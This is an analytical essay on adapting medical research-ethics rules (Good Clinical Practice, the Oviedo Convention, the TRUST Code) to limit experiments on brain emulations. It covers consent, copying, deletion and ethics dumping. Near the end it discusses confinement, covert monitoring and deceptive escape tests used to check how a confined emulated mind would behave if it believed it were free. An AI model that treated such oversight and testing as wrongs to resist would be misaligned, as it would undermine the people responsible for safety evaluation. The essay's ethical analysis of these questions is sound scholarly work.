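# Medical research-ethics rules as a model for binding limits on brain-emulation experiments

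## Emulation experiments, ethics dumping and three sets of research rules

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working structure of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. The source person is the person whose scanned brain it copies. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse brain, but researchers and at least one company are trying. An emulation experiment is a study that runs, alters, stresses, copies or deletes an emulation to learn something or to build a product. If researchers succeed in making emulations, these experiments might harm a subject that no law recognises.

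Medical research offers a partial precedent for limits on brain-emulation experiments. Trials on people have long crossed borders, sometimes to countries with weaker rules, and regulators and governments have responded with shared standards, conditions on foreign data, and a treaty. Very little has been published on whether limits on emulation experiments could work the same way. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the fullest recent survey of the science, state in their preface that they do not examine its ethics, while writers on cross-border research ethics focus on people, communities, animals and the environment. Connecting the two subjects therefore means arguing by analogy, and the analogy fails in places.

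### What an emulation is, and why experiments on one could do harm

Zanichelli and colleagues take their definition of emulation from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain it models by any means, while an emulation does so by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

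The line is harder to draw in numbers. The web edition of the survey *State of Brain Emulation 2025* requires a minimal brain emulation to cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses (the contacts between neurons), distinguish cell types, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. It counts a model as "whole brain" if it has 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, whereas the October 2025 text required 90% of the neurons. A drafter who borrowed the definition would have to choose a figure, and neither figure helps determine whether the emulation can suffer.

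One reason Zanichelli and colleagues give for building emulations is that clinicians could try out neurological and psychiatric treatments faster and more cheaply than in living patients. But an emulation of a depressed patient that was accurate enough to show whether a drug works would presumably have to reproduce the depression, and if it can feel anything, it might well feel depressed. Checking an emulation also involves interfering with it, since Zanichelli and colleagues want verification to include its responses to controlled perturbations.

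A laboratory could also do things to an emulation that no clinic can do to a patient. It could copy the emulation, so that one source person's consent yields any number of subjects, and edit each copy differently. It could pause a copy mid-experience, save its state, and restart it from there any number of times. Each such run (one execution of one copy, from start to stop) would begin with no memory of the last. The laboratory could then delete the copy. A deleted emulation could not complain, leave or sue, as a patient who suffers in a trial can, and the developer may hold the only trace that the run took place. These are inferences from the fact that an emulation would be a program and a file. People in the field see such properties as benefits. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) lists being editable and running faster than real time among the attractions of a future human upload.

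Whether any of it is harmful depends on whether the emulation can feel, and nobody knows how to establish that. Anyone drafting the rules would have to decide what to do without knowing.

### Where the science stands

To build an emulation, a team has to record a brain's activity, map its wiring, and turn both into a running model. The mapping destroys the brain, because technicians fix the tissue after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

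Complete maps of this kind, called connectomes, exist only for small animals, chiefly the worm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, and the fruit fly, with about 140,000. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest dense reconstruction for the mouse is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording lags behind mapping, and no team has individually recorded nearly all the neurons of any animal. The closest attempts reach about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues describe emulation for mice and humans as still "at the proof-of-concept stage".

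*CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a supercomputer simulator, lists among its predecessors a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, which ran on 14,012 graphics processors. Nobody has a wiring map of an entire human brain, so this model is a simulation that cannot reproduce any particular person's wiring.

A three-page digest of the survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for low hundreds of millions of dollars. It puts human emulation "in about a decade or more", and only if governments, philanthropists and industry form a coalition that could spend over $10 billion. Eon Systems, the San Francisco startup that Andregg runs, is more hopeful and plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit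 fly*.

### The fly that Eon Systems called an upload

In March 2026 Eon released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans itself and eats. Andregg announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly and called the result "a real uploaded animal". He added that nobody knows what its experience is, and that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously. He put its "behavior accuracy" at 91% but did not explain in the post how it was measured.

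Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which followed two days later, describes the mechanism. The brain is a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. It has the wiring of an adult fly, and all its neurons follow one simple rule: each accumulates input, leaks some of it, and fires when it reaches a threshold. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons. The model computes the brain's response over 15 milliseconds, and Eon then reads the activity of a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Those signals steer controllers already trained by imitation to walk like a fly. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

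In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, objects to the word "upload", mainly on the grounds that the body model produces the impressive behaviour. Walking and grooming are routines inside the body model that the brain model only switches on, and even a random signal fed into such a body could produce movement that looks like a fly's. The foundation wants evidence that the internal activity matches a living fly's, and asks whether the model carries an individual fly's memories or synaptic strengths. If it does not, the foundation calls it "a generic model, not an upload".

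The two sides largely agree on the facts. In its technical post, Eon concedes that its engineers chose by hand how brain signals map onto movement, that the visual input is currently "decorative", and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?", 2026), an outside account in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes similar limits. Only the wiring and the number of contacts were measured. Researchers predicted the rest with another model or set it to a single value for the whole brain. When they tested the 2024 model's predictions on live flies, some held and some did not.

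Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Shiu holds equity in Eon and co-authored the Zanichelli survey, while the foundation runs its own project on how to validate emulations. Still, the foundation has the stronger argument if an emulation has to copy a particular brain, because a model that treats all neurons alike and cannot form long-term memories has lost most of what could make one fly differ from another. The loss may matter less in flies than in people. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that fly brains vary little between animals and their wiring drives function, whereas learning plays a much larger role in the mammalian cortex.

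In September 2026 a new connectome of the male fly became free to download, and hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault, writing about these demonstrations, insists that no one has uploaded a fly and that the models are not conscious. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, agrees that the fly connectome is unlikely to be sentient, but reports "a nagging feeling of wrongness" at the hundreds of demonstrations. For anyone drafting rules, the episode suggests that little prevents people from experimenting on a brain map once it is published. It also shows the danger of basing a rule on the terms developers use. A rule that applied to whatever its maker called an upload would have covered Eon's fly, but would miss a human emulation sold as a productivity model.

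### Ethics dumping

Ethics dumping means moving research to a place with weaker rules or weaker enforcement because it would not be allowed at home. *Ethics Dumping* (Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues, 2021) traces the phrase to the European Commission, which coined it in 2014 out of concern that European organisations were doing research outside the EU that Europe would not accept.

One of the cases they collect comes from medical research on the brain. In 2013 the British press reported that a neuroscientist at a UK university was experimenting on primates in Nairobi to find treatments for stroke, spinal cord injury and motor neurone disease. He accepted that Britain would not have allowed the work. The Nairobi facility also used wild-caught animals, which UK rules forbid. The subjects could neither consent nor complain, and in that respect the case is closer to an emulation experiment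 than a drug trial with badly informed patients is.

The Commission responded through its research budget. TRUST, an EU initiative, wrote a Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings, which has 23 short articles grouped under fairness, respect, care and honesty. TRUST renamed it the TRUST Code in June 2023. According to *Europe's biggest research fund cracks down on 'ethics dumping'* (Nordling, 2018), a Commission official announced on 29 June 2018 that applicants to Horizon 2020, the EU's €80-billion research fund, would face closer scrutiny for ethics dumping. The fund later required adherence to the code.

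Emulation experiments fit the idea of ethics dumping only in part. Schroeder and colleagues counted an international collaboration as a case if it took place in a low- or middle-income country with a partner from a rich one, did something that the partner's home country would prohibit, severely restrict or regard as unethical, and caused harm or exploitation. An emulation developer needs neither a local partner nor a poor country. It could rent servers in any place that lacks a rule, including a rich country, and bring the subject along as a file. Strong ties with local researchers and communities, the remedy that Schroeder and colleagues recommend most warmly, would then protect nobody. The idea still covers the behaviour they call double standards, where a researcher knows what the home rules forbid and goes elsewhere to do it.

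### Three instruments, and how hard each one binds

Good Clinical Practice (GCP) is the standard for designing, conducting, recording and reporting trials on people. It is set out in ICH E6, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, where drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common technical requirements. A trial's sponsor (the company or body that initiates the trial and is responsible for it) and an inspector in another country work from the same list of duties in the guideline. One duty is to get approval from an ethics committee, which is independent of the researchers, before the trial starts.

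The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts data from foreign trials it did not clear in advance, provided that the trials followed GCP and the FDA can check the data, on site if necessary. The agency has little power over a clinic in another country, but it can refuse to accept the clinic's results. This is a market-access condition, a rule under which a regulator accepts a product, or the data behind it, only if the developer followed specified practices, wherever the work took place.

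The Oviedo Convention is a treaty on human rights and biomedicine that the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in 1997. States that ratify it agree to give effect to its protections in their own law, including those for people who take part in research. It does not bind other states.

Only some of this is binding. A binding rule has a consequence that somebody can enforce, whereas guidance describes good conduct and leaves the consequence to others. ICH E6 on its own is guidance, and GCP gains force where a law makes it a duty or a regulator makes it a condition. The TRUST Code went through a similar change. The Council of the European Union "invites" member states to apply it, in the 2021 wording that TRUST reproduces, and nothing happens to a state that declines. Under a research grant agreement, however, the Commission can audit a project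 after a substantial breach of ethical principles and can cut or end the grant in severe cases, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Mechanisms to prevent unethical research and funding* (2021). This gives the Commission leverage, but only over those who want its money. Any proposed limit on emulation experiments would likewise be binding only if somebody could enforce a consequence against a developer that ignored it.

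### A worked example

Suppose a firm scans the brain of a consenting volunteer and builds an emulation from the scan. (Present methods would require the volunteer to be dead before the scan; a future method might not.) In a country with no rules on emulation experiments, the firm makes 400 edited variants and runs each once, looking for one that can concentrate for longer. It keeps the best one, whose work it sells to customers abroad, and deletes the other 399. Eight of the 400 runs, or 2%, cause severe distress.

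The firm has broken no law where it did the work. The volunteer agreed to a scan and may never have heard of the variants. The customers buy finished work and could not tell from it how the firm selected the worker. The 2% figure settles little by itself, because medical trials also go ahead in the knowledge that some participants may come to serious harm. But in a medical trial the participants have agreed to the risk, an ethics committee has weighed it beforehand, and somebody has a duty to consider stopping when the first participant is badly hurt. Here nobody had to consider stopping after the first distressed run.

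To limit what this firm did, with the medical instruments as a pattern, a drafter would have to:

1. decide which emulations the rules protect, and so whether the 400 variants count as subjects;
2. get regulators and developers to agree on one standard for emulation experiments, as drug regulators did with GCP;
3. attach a consequence to the standard, by refusing results that come from experiments which break it;
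4. bind governments, so that fewer countries are left without rules;
5. extend the condition from data to products, because this firm submits no data to anyone and sells only the winner's work;
6. find a way to check what happened in runs that leave behind no patients, no clinic and possibly no files;
7. estimate whether the threat of losing the market would outweigh what the firm gains from running the experiment and hiding it;
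8. judge how much of the scheme the medical precedents support, and how much rests on analogy alone.

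## Deciding which emulations the rules would protect

Medical research rules apply once somebody becomes a participant, and the people who drafted them never had to ask whether a patient could be one. Anyone drafting limits on emulation experiments would first have to decide whether an emulation can be a participant. In the worked example, the firm needed nobody's approval if its 400 variants are only files, but if they are participants, it experimented on all of them without consent or review.

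### What the medical texts cover

The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Dignity* (1997), known as the Oviedo Convention, obliges states in its first article to protect the dignity and identity of all "human beings" and to guarantee "everyone" respect for their integrity and other rights. It defines neither term. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the protection of Human Rights* (1997), a commentary that is not an authoritative interpretation, the member states could not agree unanimously on what "everyone" meant and left it to national law. The commentary's only guidance on "human being" is a generally accepted principle that dignity and identity deserve respect as soon as life begins. The disagreement was presumably about embryos, not software.

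An emulation fits these words badly, because the preamble describes the individual as a member of the human species and the treaty concerns the application of biology and medicine to people. A state could still define "everyone" in its own law to include emulations, and Article 27 leaves each state free to protect more than the treaty requires, but other states would not have to do the same.

The treaty's research protocol, the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (2005), comes closer to covering emulations. It applies to research "in the health field involving interventions on human beings", and defines interventions to include physical interventions and any others that put the person's psychological health at risk. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (2005) gives questionnaires about sexual history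 or certain psychiatric disorders as an example, and excludes slight and temporary distress. The protocol therefore already recognises harm that does not depend on touching anyone's body, which is the only kind an emulation could suffer, but it covers such harm only in human beings.

The firm might also escape the protocol by arguing that its work was outside the "health field", even if a court ruled that the variants were human beings. The commentary acknowledges that the field is hard to delimit, and lists research into the mechanisms of health and disease along with diagnosis, treatment and prevention. A firm looking for a worker with better concentration could argue that it was developing a product.

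GCP offers emulations even less protection. It applies to clinical trials "involving human participants", according to *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*, a summary from the EU's drug regulator, EMA. The latest revision replaced "trial subject" with "trial participant", as ACRP's *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025) shows, but the word "human" excludes emulations under either version. A company that tried a drug on an emulated patient would presumably treat the work as a laboratory test of the kind done before a trial starts.

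Article 5 of the protocol would even encourage emulation experiments. It allows research on people only if no alternative of comparable effectiveness exists, and the Council of Europe commentary lists computer modelling as one such alternative. An emulation that accurately predicted a patient's response to a drug would qualify, and researchers might then have to use it in place of the patient, even though an emulation that accurate might suffer too. The commentary adds that the protocol does not authorise unethical alternatives, and it refers readers to a separate European treaty for animal experiments, but there is no such treaty for emulations.

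### How far the source person is protected

A living volunteer who lets a firm scan their brain for health research is a research participant in the ordinary sense. The protocol covers interventions designed to obtain biological materials or data, and it requires researchers to describe any further uses they foresee for the data, including commercial ones, before asking for consent. A firm bound by the protocol would break this rule if it already planned to make and sell edited variants but told the volunteer only about the scan.

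This protection does not last long. The protocol does not address research on the bodies of dead people, or on archived biological materials and personal data. Current mapping methods work only on dead tissue, so a source person would lose the protocol's protection before mapping began. If a future method left the volunteer alive, the scan would probably become archived data once the study that collected it ended, although the commentary notes that research on archived data may still go to an ethics committee.

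Article 22 of the Convention might fill part of the gap. It says that a body part removed during an intervention may be stored and used for a new purpose only with appropriate information and consent procedures. That could cover slices of brain, but the rule is harder to apply to a wiring map computed from the slices, and harder still to apply to an emulation built from the map and then edited.

### Four places to draw the line

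The simplest option is to protect only the source person. The rules could require specific consent to building, copying, editing and selling an emulation, and this requirement could still apply after the person's death. This needs no theory of consciousness, and lawyers would recognise it as an extension of the law on tissue and data. In the worked example, the firm would have had to tell the volunteer about the 400 variants. But if the volunteer had agreed, the firm could have gone ahead as it did, and the eight runs that caused severe distress would have been lawful uses of the volunteer's data.

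Drafters could also base an emulation's protection on that of the animal or person it copies. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes this as a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals. According to the bioethics news site BioEdge, the principle is that researchers should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg argues that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. He expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so he prefers to be "better safe than sorry". Laboratories might give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. He also thinks it is better to assume that emulated humans can feel, even if we doubt it.

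Applying the rules for mice to mouse emulations and the rules for people to human emulations is attractive to a drafter because most of those rules already exist. The gaps in existing law would carry over too. The European treaty on animal experiments covers vertebrates, so it would not protect an emulated fly. Painkillers would help in a study of vision but would ruin a study of pain. For pain studies, Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation, which would rule the study out.

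The analogy becomes less reliable as an emulation differs more from its original. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical emulation called Emma, which a company makes by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma has no single original, so a rule that covered only copies of one particular brain would not protect her, and a developer might escape such a rule by blending two scans. The 400 variants raise a milder form of the problem, since each edit makes the volunteer a poorer guide to what the variant feels. It would be safer to define the protected class by its origin, so that it included any running model built from scans of human brains, however much the developer had edited or mixed them.

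Another option is to protect only emulations that pass a threshold. Brain size is easy to measure but a poor test. A threshold set at the number of neurons in a human brain would cover the 86-billion-neuron simulation mentioned earlier, which copies nobody, but might miss an accurate emulation of half a person's brain. A threshold based on evidence that an emulation is conscious and has moral interests (interests that count in their own right) makes more sense. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the probability that Emma meets both conditions at 50% or more. They think it unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the probability that her interests are comparable to an ordinary human's below 1%. They argue that even 1% is far more risk than people accept from airlines or drinks companies. They also cite Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who would extend moral consideration to an AI system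 at a probability of one in a thousand.

In the worked example, a 1% probability means that the firm's 399 deletions amount to about four expected deaths, if deleting a variant is as bad as killing a person. That average is slightly misleading, because the variants are so alike that the same doubt applies to all of them. It would be more accurate to say that the firm took a single 1% chance of doing something as bad as killing 399 people.

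A practical weakness of evidence thresholds is that the developer holds the evidence. Bradley and Saad point out that Emma's makers have an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, whether or not they prevent the suffering. A firm could edit a variant until it stopped reporting distress, then submit its reports as evidence. The obvious remedy is to presume that any working emulation of a human brain is protected unless the developer can prove otherwise to an independent reviewer. Combined with Sandberg's analogy, this looks like the most workable of the available approaches, because it could be applied before the uncertainty is resolved.

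The strictest course is prohibition. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial conscious experience or knowingly risks doing so. Bradley and Saad would instead delay systems like Emma unless and until developers resolve the ethical problems. The Oviedo Convention is a partial precedent for banning the creation of something before agreeing on its status. Article 18 prohibits creating human embryos for research, although the states that drafted the treaty could not agree on who the word "everyone" covered.

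A ban would have stopped the firm before its first run. It would also stop work on treatments, and possibly the research that could tell us whether a ban is needed. Sandberg doubts that reasoning alone will show whether software can suffer, and thinks the first useful evidence may come from building a human emulation and asking it. Developers would also object that less scrupulous rivals will build emulations anyway. Bradley and Saad reply that this argument is self-fulfilling if every company acts on it. This is a fair moral criticism of the companies, but it doesn't help a single government deal with a rival abroad.

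### The case against protecting emulations

Some people think that consciousness depends on biology, so software cannot be conscious however faithfully it copies a brain. Bradley and Saad consider this view unpopular and poorly supported. They cite a 2020 survey in which about 22% of philosophers of mind rejected or leaned towards rejecting consciousness in future AI systems, while about 50% accepted it or leaned that way. In a separate survey of consciousness scientists, 67% thought machines could be conscious and 12% thought they could not. Neither question was specifically about emulations, and surveys cannot settle whether emulations would be conscious. But to ignore emulations entirely, a legislator would have to be confident in a minority view.

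An inaccurate emulation might still have feelings. Some people doubt that emulation will work, and the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has argued against much of the optimism about it. If an emulation is a bad copy, the analogy with its original is weaker, and the Eon fly shows how much a model can leave out and still be called an upload. But early in her development Emma passes through states like dreaming or psychosis, in which she plausibly has fragmented experiences. Inaccuracy makes an emulation less useful to a drug company, and it may also make the emulation's life worse. Sandberg worries that flawed scans will produce brain-damaged emulations, which researchers would have a duty to look after.

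The objection that should trouble a drafter most is that protecting emulations could harm patients. If emulations feel nothing, every experiment that a rule prevents delays a treatment or uses up laboratory animals for no benefit. Some researchers already assume they can experiment on simulations without limits. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 supercomputer study of the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease, in which the researchers remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on living people, have no limitations. A sensible rule would allow that study, since it simulated certain networks and did not copy a whole working brain. But restricting experiments on full emulations of patients would unavoidably hold back medicine, because those emulations would be both the most useful to it and the most likely to suffer.

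Some US states, including Idaho and Utah, have passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. A court would probably treat an emulation as artificial intelligence because it is software that does cognitive work, though a lawyer could argue that a copy of a human mind is something else. Even if these laws applied, a state could still protect emulations. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties, such as the right to own property or bring a lawsuit. Animals lack it, but animal-welfare law still requires laboratories to care for them. A state that denied personhood to emulations could likewise forbid firms to torment them, though it could not easily let them sue.

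### Consent

Suppose a drafter decides to protect human emulations and borrows the clauses of the medical texts. The Council of Europe protocol requires consent to be informed, free, express, specific and documented. In the worked example, there are 400 subjects, but only the volunteer has signed.

If the law treats a copy as the same person as the volunteer, the volunteer's signature counts as the copy's own earlier decision. Article 9 of the Convention requires doctors to take a patient's earlier wishes into account when the patient can no longer express any. According to the Council of Europe commentary, doctors need not always follow those wishes, for example when the patient expressed them long ago and science has since advanced. Unlike that patient, a copy that can speak can say what it wants now, so the old signature should not override its current wishes.

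If the law treats the copy as a different person, the volunteer resembles a guardian. Guardians can authorise research only on someone who lacks the capacity to consent, and only if the research offers that person a real and direct benefit or, in exceptional cases, aims to help people with the same condition at minimal risk and burden. The concentration experiment offers the variants no benefit. On both readings, then, the volunteer can consent to the scan, and perhaps to the making of a first copy, but cannot give up the copies' interests.

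The firm might instead ask each copy for consent, but Bradley and Saad see several difficulties with this. Developers shape an emulation's mind before it can agree to anything, so its consent comes too late to cover the shaping and may be a product of it. Consent also has to be informed, but safety testing may depend on deceiving the emulation. A firm could also use saved states to get around a refusal, restoring the copy to the moment before it was asked and rephrasing the question until one copy said yes. Nobody can do this to a patient, so a consent clause for emulations would have to count every attempt and treat the first refusal as final.

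Even if an emulation sincerely consented to an experiment, it would do so from a weak position. The Council of Europe commentary on the protocol describes prisoners and other detained people as constantly dependent on those who provide their food and health care. An emulation would depend on the firm for the compute that keeps it running. The protocol allows research that doesn't directly benefit detained participants only if other participants couldn't be used with comparable effect, the research aims to benefit detained people, and the risk and burden are minimal. Applied to emulations, these conditions would permit a gentle study of how to prevent their distress, but not experiments to find a more profitable worker.

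### Withdrawal when a saved state remains

A trial participant can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and go home, but an emulation that withdraws has nowhere to go. The firm might pause it, delete it, or keep it running outside the study, and the emulation might well regard deletion as worse than the experiment. Medicine has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The commentary on the protocol accepts that doctors need not act on a withdrawal immediately if stopping a treatment abruptly would be dangerous, but it requires them to explain the risks and seek consent for continuing. An emulation rule could similarly require the firm to end the experiment at once and ask the emulation what should happen to it next.

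If the firm saved the copy's state before the refusal, it can start another copy that has not refused anything. The new copy might legally count as a new participant, but it is hard to think of better evidence of what it would say than the refusal of a near-identical mind in identical circumstances. A workable clause might bar the firm from using any earlier saved state of that copy in the same study. The bar should also cover slightly edited states, or the firm could get around it with a trivial change.

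The volunteer may also want to withdraw consent later. The Convention allows a person who authorised an intervention on somebody else to withdraw the authorisation only in that other person's interest. By analogy, the volunteer could stop the firm from making new copies from the scan but could not insist that it delete copies already running. This would surprise people who think of an emulation as their own data, but it follows from treating the copy as a person.

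### Minimal risk and burden

For people who cannot consent, the protocol limits research that does not directly benefit them to minimal risk and burden. Any expected harm to health or discomfort must be very slight and temporary. Taking a single blood sample from a child would generally fall within these limits.

Borrowing the word "temporary" is dangerous because a firm that can restore a copy to an earlier state can make any distress temporary, in the sense that no later copy remembers it. A rule would have to be based on the discomfort during the run, whatever the firm erases afterwards, and on its duration in the emulation's own time. In one stage of Emma's story, she experiences about 10 million subjective years in just under two calendar years. A single copy running at that speed would experience more than 500 years in one hour of laboratory time.

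Copying also makes it more likely that at least one emulation will suffer. If each of the 400 variants in the worked example had a 2% chance of severe distress, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would suffer it would be over 99.9%. The same is true of large medical trials, but recruiting patients is slow and expensive, while starting another copy takes only compute. At the same rate, a million copies would mean about 20,000 severely distressed runs. The rules therefore need to limit the number of copies as well as the risk to each one. The protocol's commentary already provides some basis for this, since reviewers of scientific quality should consider whether a study can reach valid conclusions with the smallest possible number of participants.

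The protocol gives the task of assessing the burden, where appropriate, to someone the participant especially trusts, such as a relative or close friend. For an emulation, this might be the source person, if still alive, or a family member. They would recognise signs of distress that an engineer might mistake for a fault. They could still miss a lot, because Emma's altered psychology might expose her to what Bradley and Saad call "alien harms", which no human can undergo or imagine.

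### Primacy of the subject

Article 2 of the Convention gives the interests and welfare of the human being priority over "the sole interest of society or science". In a hospital this mostly means that doctors must not sacrifice a patient for results. An emulation made for an experiment exists only because somebody wanted results, so the clause would have to govern what happens to the emulation after the developer has them.

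The test case is the firm's deletion of 399 imperfect emulations during model selection, a practice that the Carboncopies foundation lists among the field's ethical issues. It is uncertain whether deletion harms the variant. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a publisher's summary of Sandberg's paper, leaves open when it is appropriate to "kill" or "revive" an emulation, and what it means to end one version while others keep running. Sandberg suggests that emulations can have partial deaths, for example when a copy is lost and researchers restore it from a backup without its latest memories. Such a loss seems less bad than permanent death.

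Each of the firm's variants had its own edits and its own run, so no surviving copy preserves what was deleted. Primacy would seem to require that the firm at least store the variants. Storage would probably cost far less than running them, and would allow a better decision later. Bradley and Saad warn that backups increase the number of beings a developer is responsible for, and that nobody has a good rule for when to make backups or how to ensure that the developer never destroys them. A drafter might accept those problems to avoid an irreversible mistake. A more effective clause would make the firm justify the number of variants before creating them, since the hardest questions arise only once they exist.

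### Compensation

The Convention provides for fair compensation for people who suffer undue damage from an intervention, and the protocol does so for people harmed by research. The eight distressed variants could not collect it, because they own nothing, have no bank account and, in most imaginable legal systems, could not bring a claim. The firm could pay the volunteer, but the volunteer was not the one who suffered. It could give the surviving variant a pleasant life, but Bradley and Saad point out that generosity to one individual does not repair a wrong to another, and the same holds between copies.

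A rule could require the developer to set aside money for each emulation's care before the first run. An independent trustee would spend it on keeping damaged copies running in good conditions, or on repairing them if they want that. The trustee could also bring claims on their behalf, which would get around laws that deny emulations personhood. But if liability depended on a surviving victim, the developer would save money by deleting anyone it had hurt. The penalty for causing severe distress should therefore be at least as high when the copy no longer exists.

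### Wrongs that research rules were not written for

Bradley and Saad list ten ways Emma's makers plausibly wrong her while trying to align her (make her goals match human values). They argue that ordinary safety methods, such as confinement, monitoring and editing goals, would be serious wrongs if done to a person. They do not claim that every emulation would experience all ten, or that ethical alignment is impossible. The table compares their list with the nearest rules in the medical texts; the matches are inferences.

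| Wrong | What the developer does to Emma | Nearest medical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her for its own purposes, foreseeing the harm | Ban on creating embryos for research |
| Destruction | Deletes whole copies | Primacy of the participant |
| Suffering | Induces fear and stress, and stages bereavements | Limits on risk and burden |
| Deception | Makes her believe that she has escaped | Informed consent |
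| Brainwashing | Erases and rewrites beliefs and goals | None specific |
| Surveillance | Monitors her behaviour and thoughts, usually without her knowledge | Privacy and confidentiality, in part |
| Exploitation | Sells her labour without paying her | Disclosure of commercial uses |
| Confinement | Keeps her in secure virtual environments | Conditions for research on detained people |
| Stunting | Limits her abilities for safety's sake | None specific |
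| Disenfranchisement | Allows her no vote, property or contracts | None |

The firm in the worked example created, hurt and destroyed its variants, and it sells the winning variant's work. If, as one hopes, it tested the winner for safety before letting customers use it, it probably did several of the other things too.

The last column has gaps because other laws protect a trial patient's job, vote and home, and because researchers have never been able to rewrite a patient's beliefs directly. An emulation might spend its whole existence inside the study or the product, with no other law to protect it. Research rules could not provide all the missing protections without expanding into labour law and a constitution. Limiting the rules to experiments is more realistic, but safety testing will still be a problem. Some of the deception practised on Emma protects the public, because her makers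 need to know how she would behave if she believed she was free. A rule requiring developers to tell emulations the truth would need an exception for such tests, and developers would then have a strong incentive to describe other experiments as safety tests.

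## Agreeing on one standard: how Good Clinical Practice spread

Even if drafters agreed on which emulations to protect, each country could still write its own rules for experiments on them. Developers would then face conflicting demands in some places and none in others. Drug regulators had a milder version of this problem, because a company that wanted to sell a medicine in several countries might have to repeat its trials for each authority. Regulators and companies therefore wrote shared standards together. Their standard for trials, Good Clinical Practice (GCP), has since spread far beyond the countries that first agreed on it.

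### How the ICH reaches agreement

The FDA, the European Commission and the Japanese health ministry founded the ICH in 1990, with the drug-industry associations of the United States, Europe and Japan as equal founders, so half of the six founding members represented companies. The ICH was formally a conference until October 2015, when it became a council as part of a reform intended to make it global, according to the European Medicines Agency's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. The Nigerian outlet SBE News (2025) reported that it had 25 members and 41 observers by November 2025.

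The FDA's *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024), a manual for the agency's staff, explains how an idea becomes a guideline. Members propose topics each autumn, a management committee ranks them, and the ICH's governing Assembly chooses among them in the spring. A small working group then writes a concept paper that defines the problem, the scope and the timetable. Once the management committee approves the paper, an expert group takes the guideline through five steps:

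1. The experts write a draft they can all accept, and each organisation's lead expert signs it on the organisation's behalf.
2. The Assembly approves the draft, and the regulators endorse it separately.
3. Each regulator publishes the draft for comment in its own region. The experts revise it in the light of the comments, and the lead experts sign again.
4. The regulators adopt the final text.
5. Each regulator puts the text into effect under its own law and procedures.

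Companies take part in most of this process. An industry delegate may lead the drafting, and industry delegates help discuss the public comments, but only regulators sign at the fourth step, according to EUPATI's guide for patients, *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*. The founding regulators also keep some privileges, such as sending two experts each to a working group, while most other members may send only one.

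Once the members have signed, the FDA can make only minor editorial changes to its own edition. Larger changes need new approval from every party, so the manual urges the agency's offices to raise objections while the experts are still drafting. The approval rule keeps countries from diverging as they implement the text, but it also means that a mistake in the signed version may remain until the next revision.

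### Thirty years of E6

The ICH released its first draft of E6 in April 1995 and adopted the guideline in May 1996. The text described the duties of sponsors and investigators (the people who run a trial at a hospital or clinic) and covered monitoring, reporting and archiving. The next substantial change came in November 2016, when the second revision, E6(R2), updated the standards for electronic records and encouraged more efficient ways of running trials. The ICH inserted the new passages into the 1996 text without rewriting it.

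Many researchers found the result too rigid. Twomey (2025) lists their complaints in *Overview of ICH E6 R3 renovation*. He heads inspections at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and was the regulatory chair of the group that rewrote the guideline. Academics thought its demands were out of proportion to the risks of many trials, and some people were applying it to studies it did not cover. Others doubted that trials could meet every requirement during a public health emergency. Some of the critics signed an open letter to the ICH and EMA.

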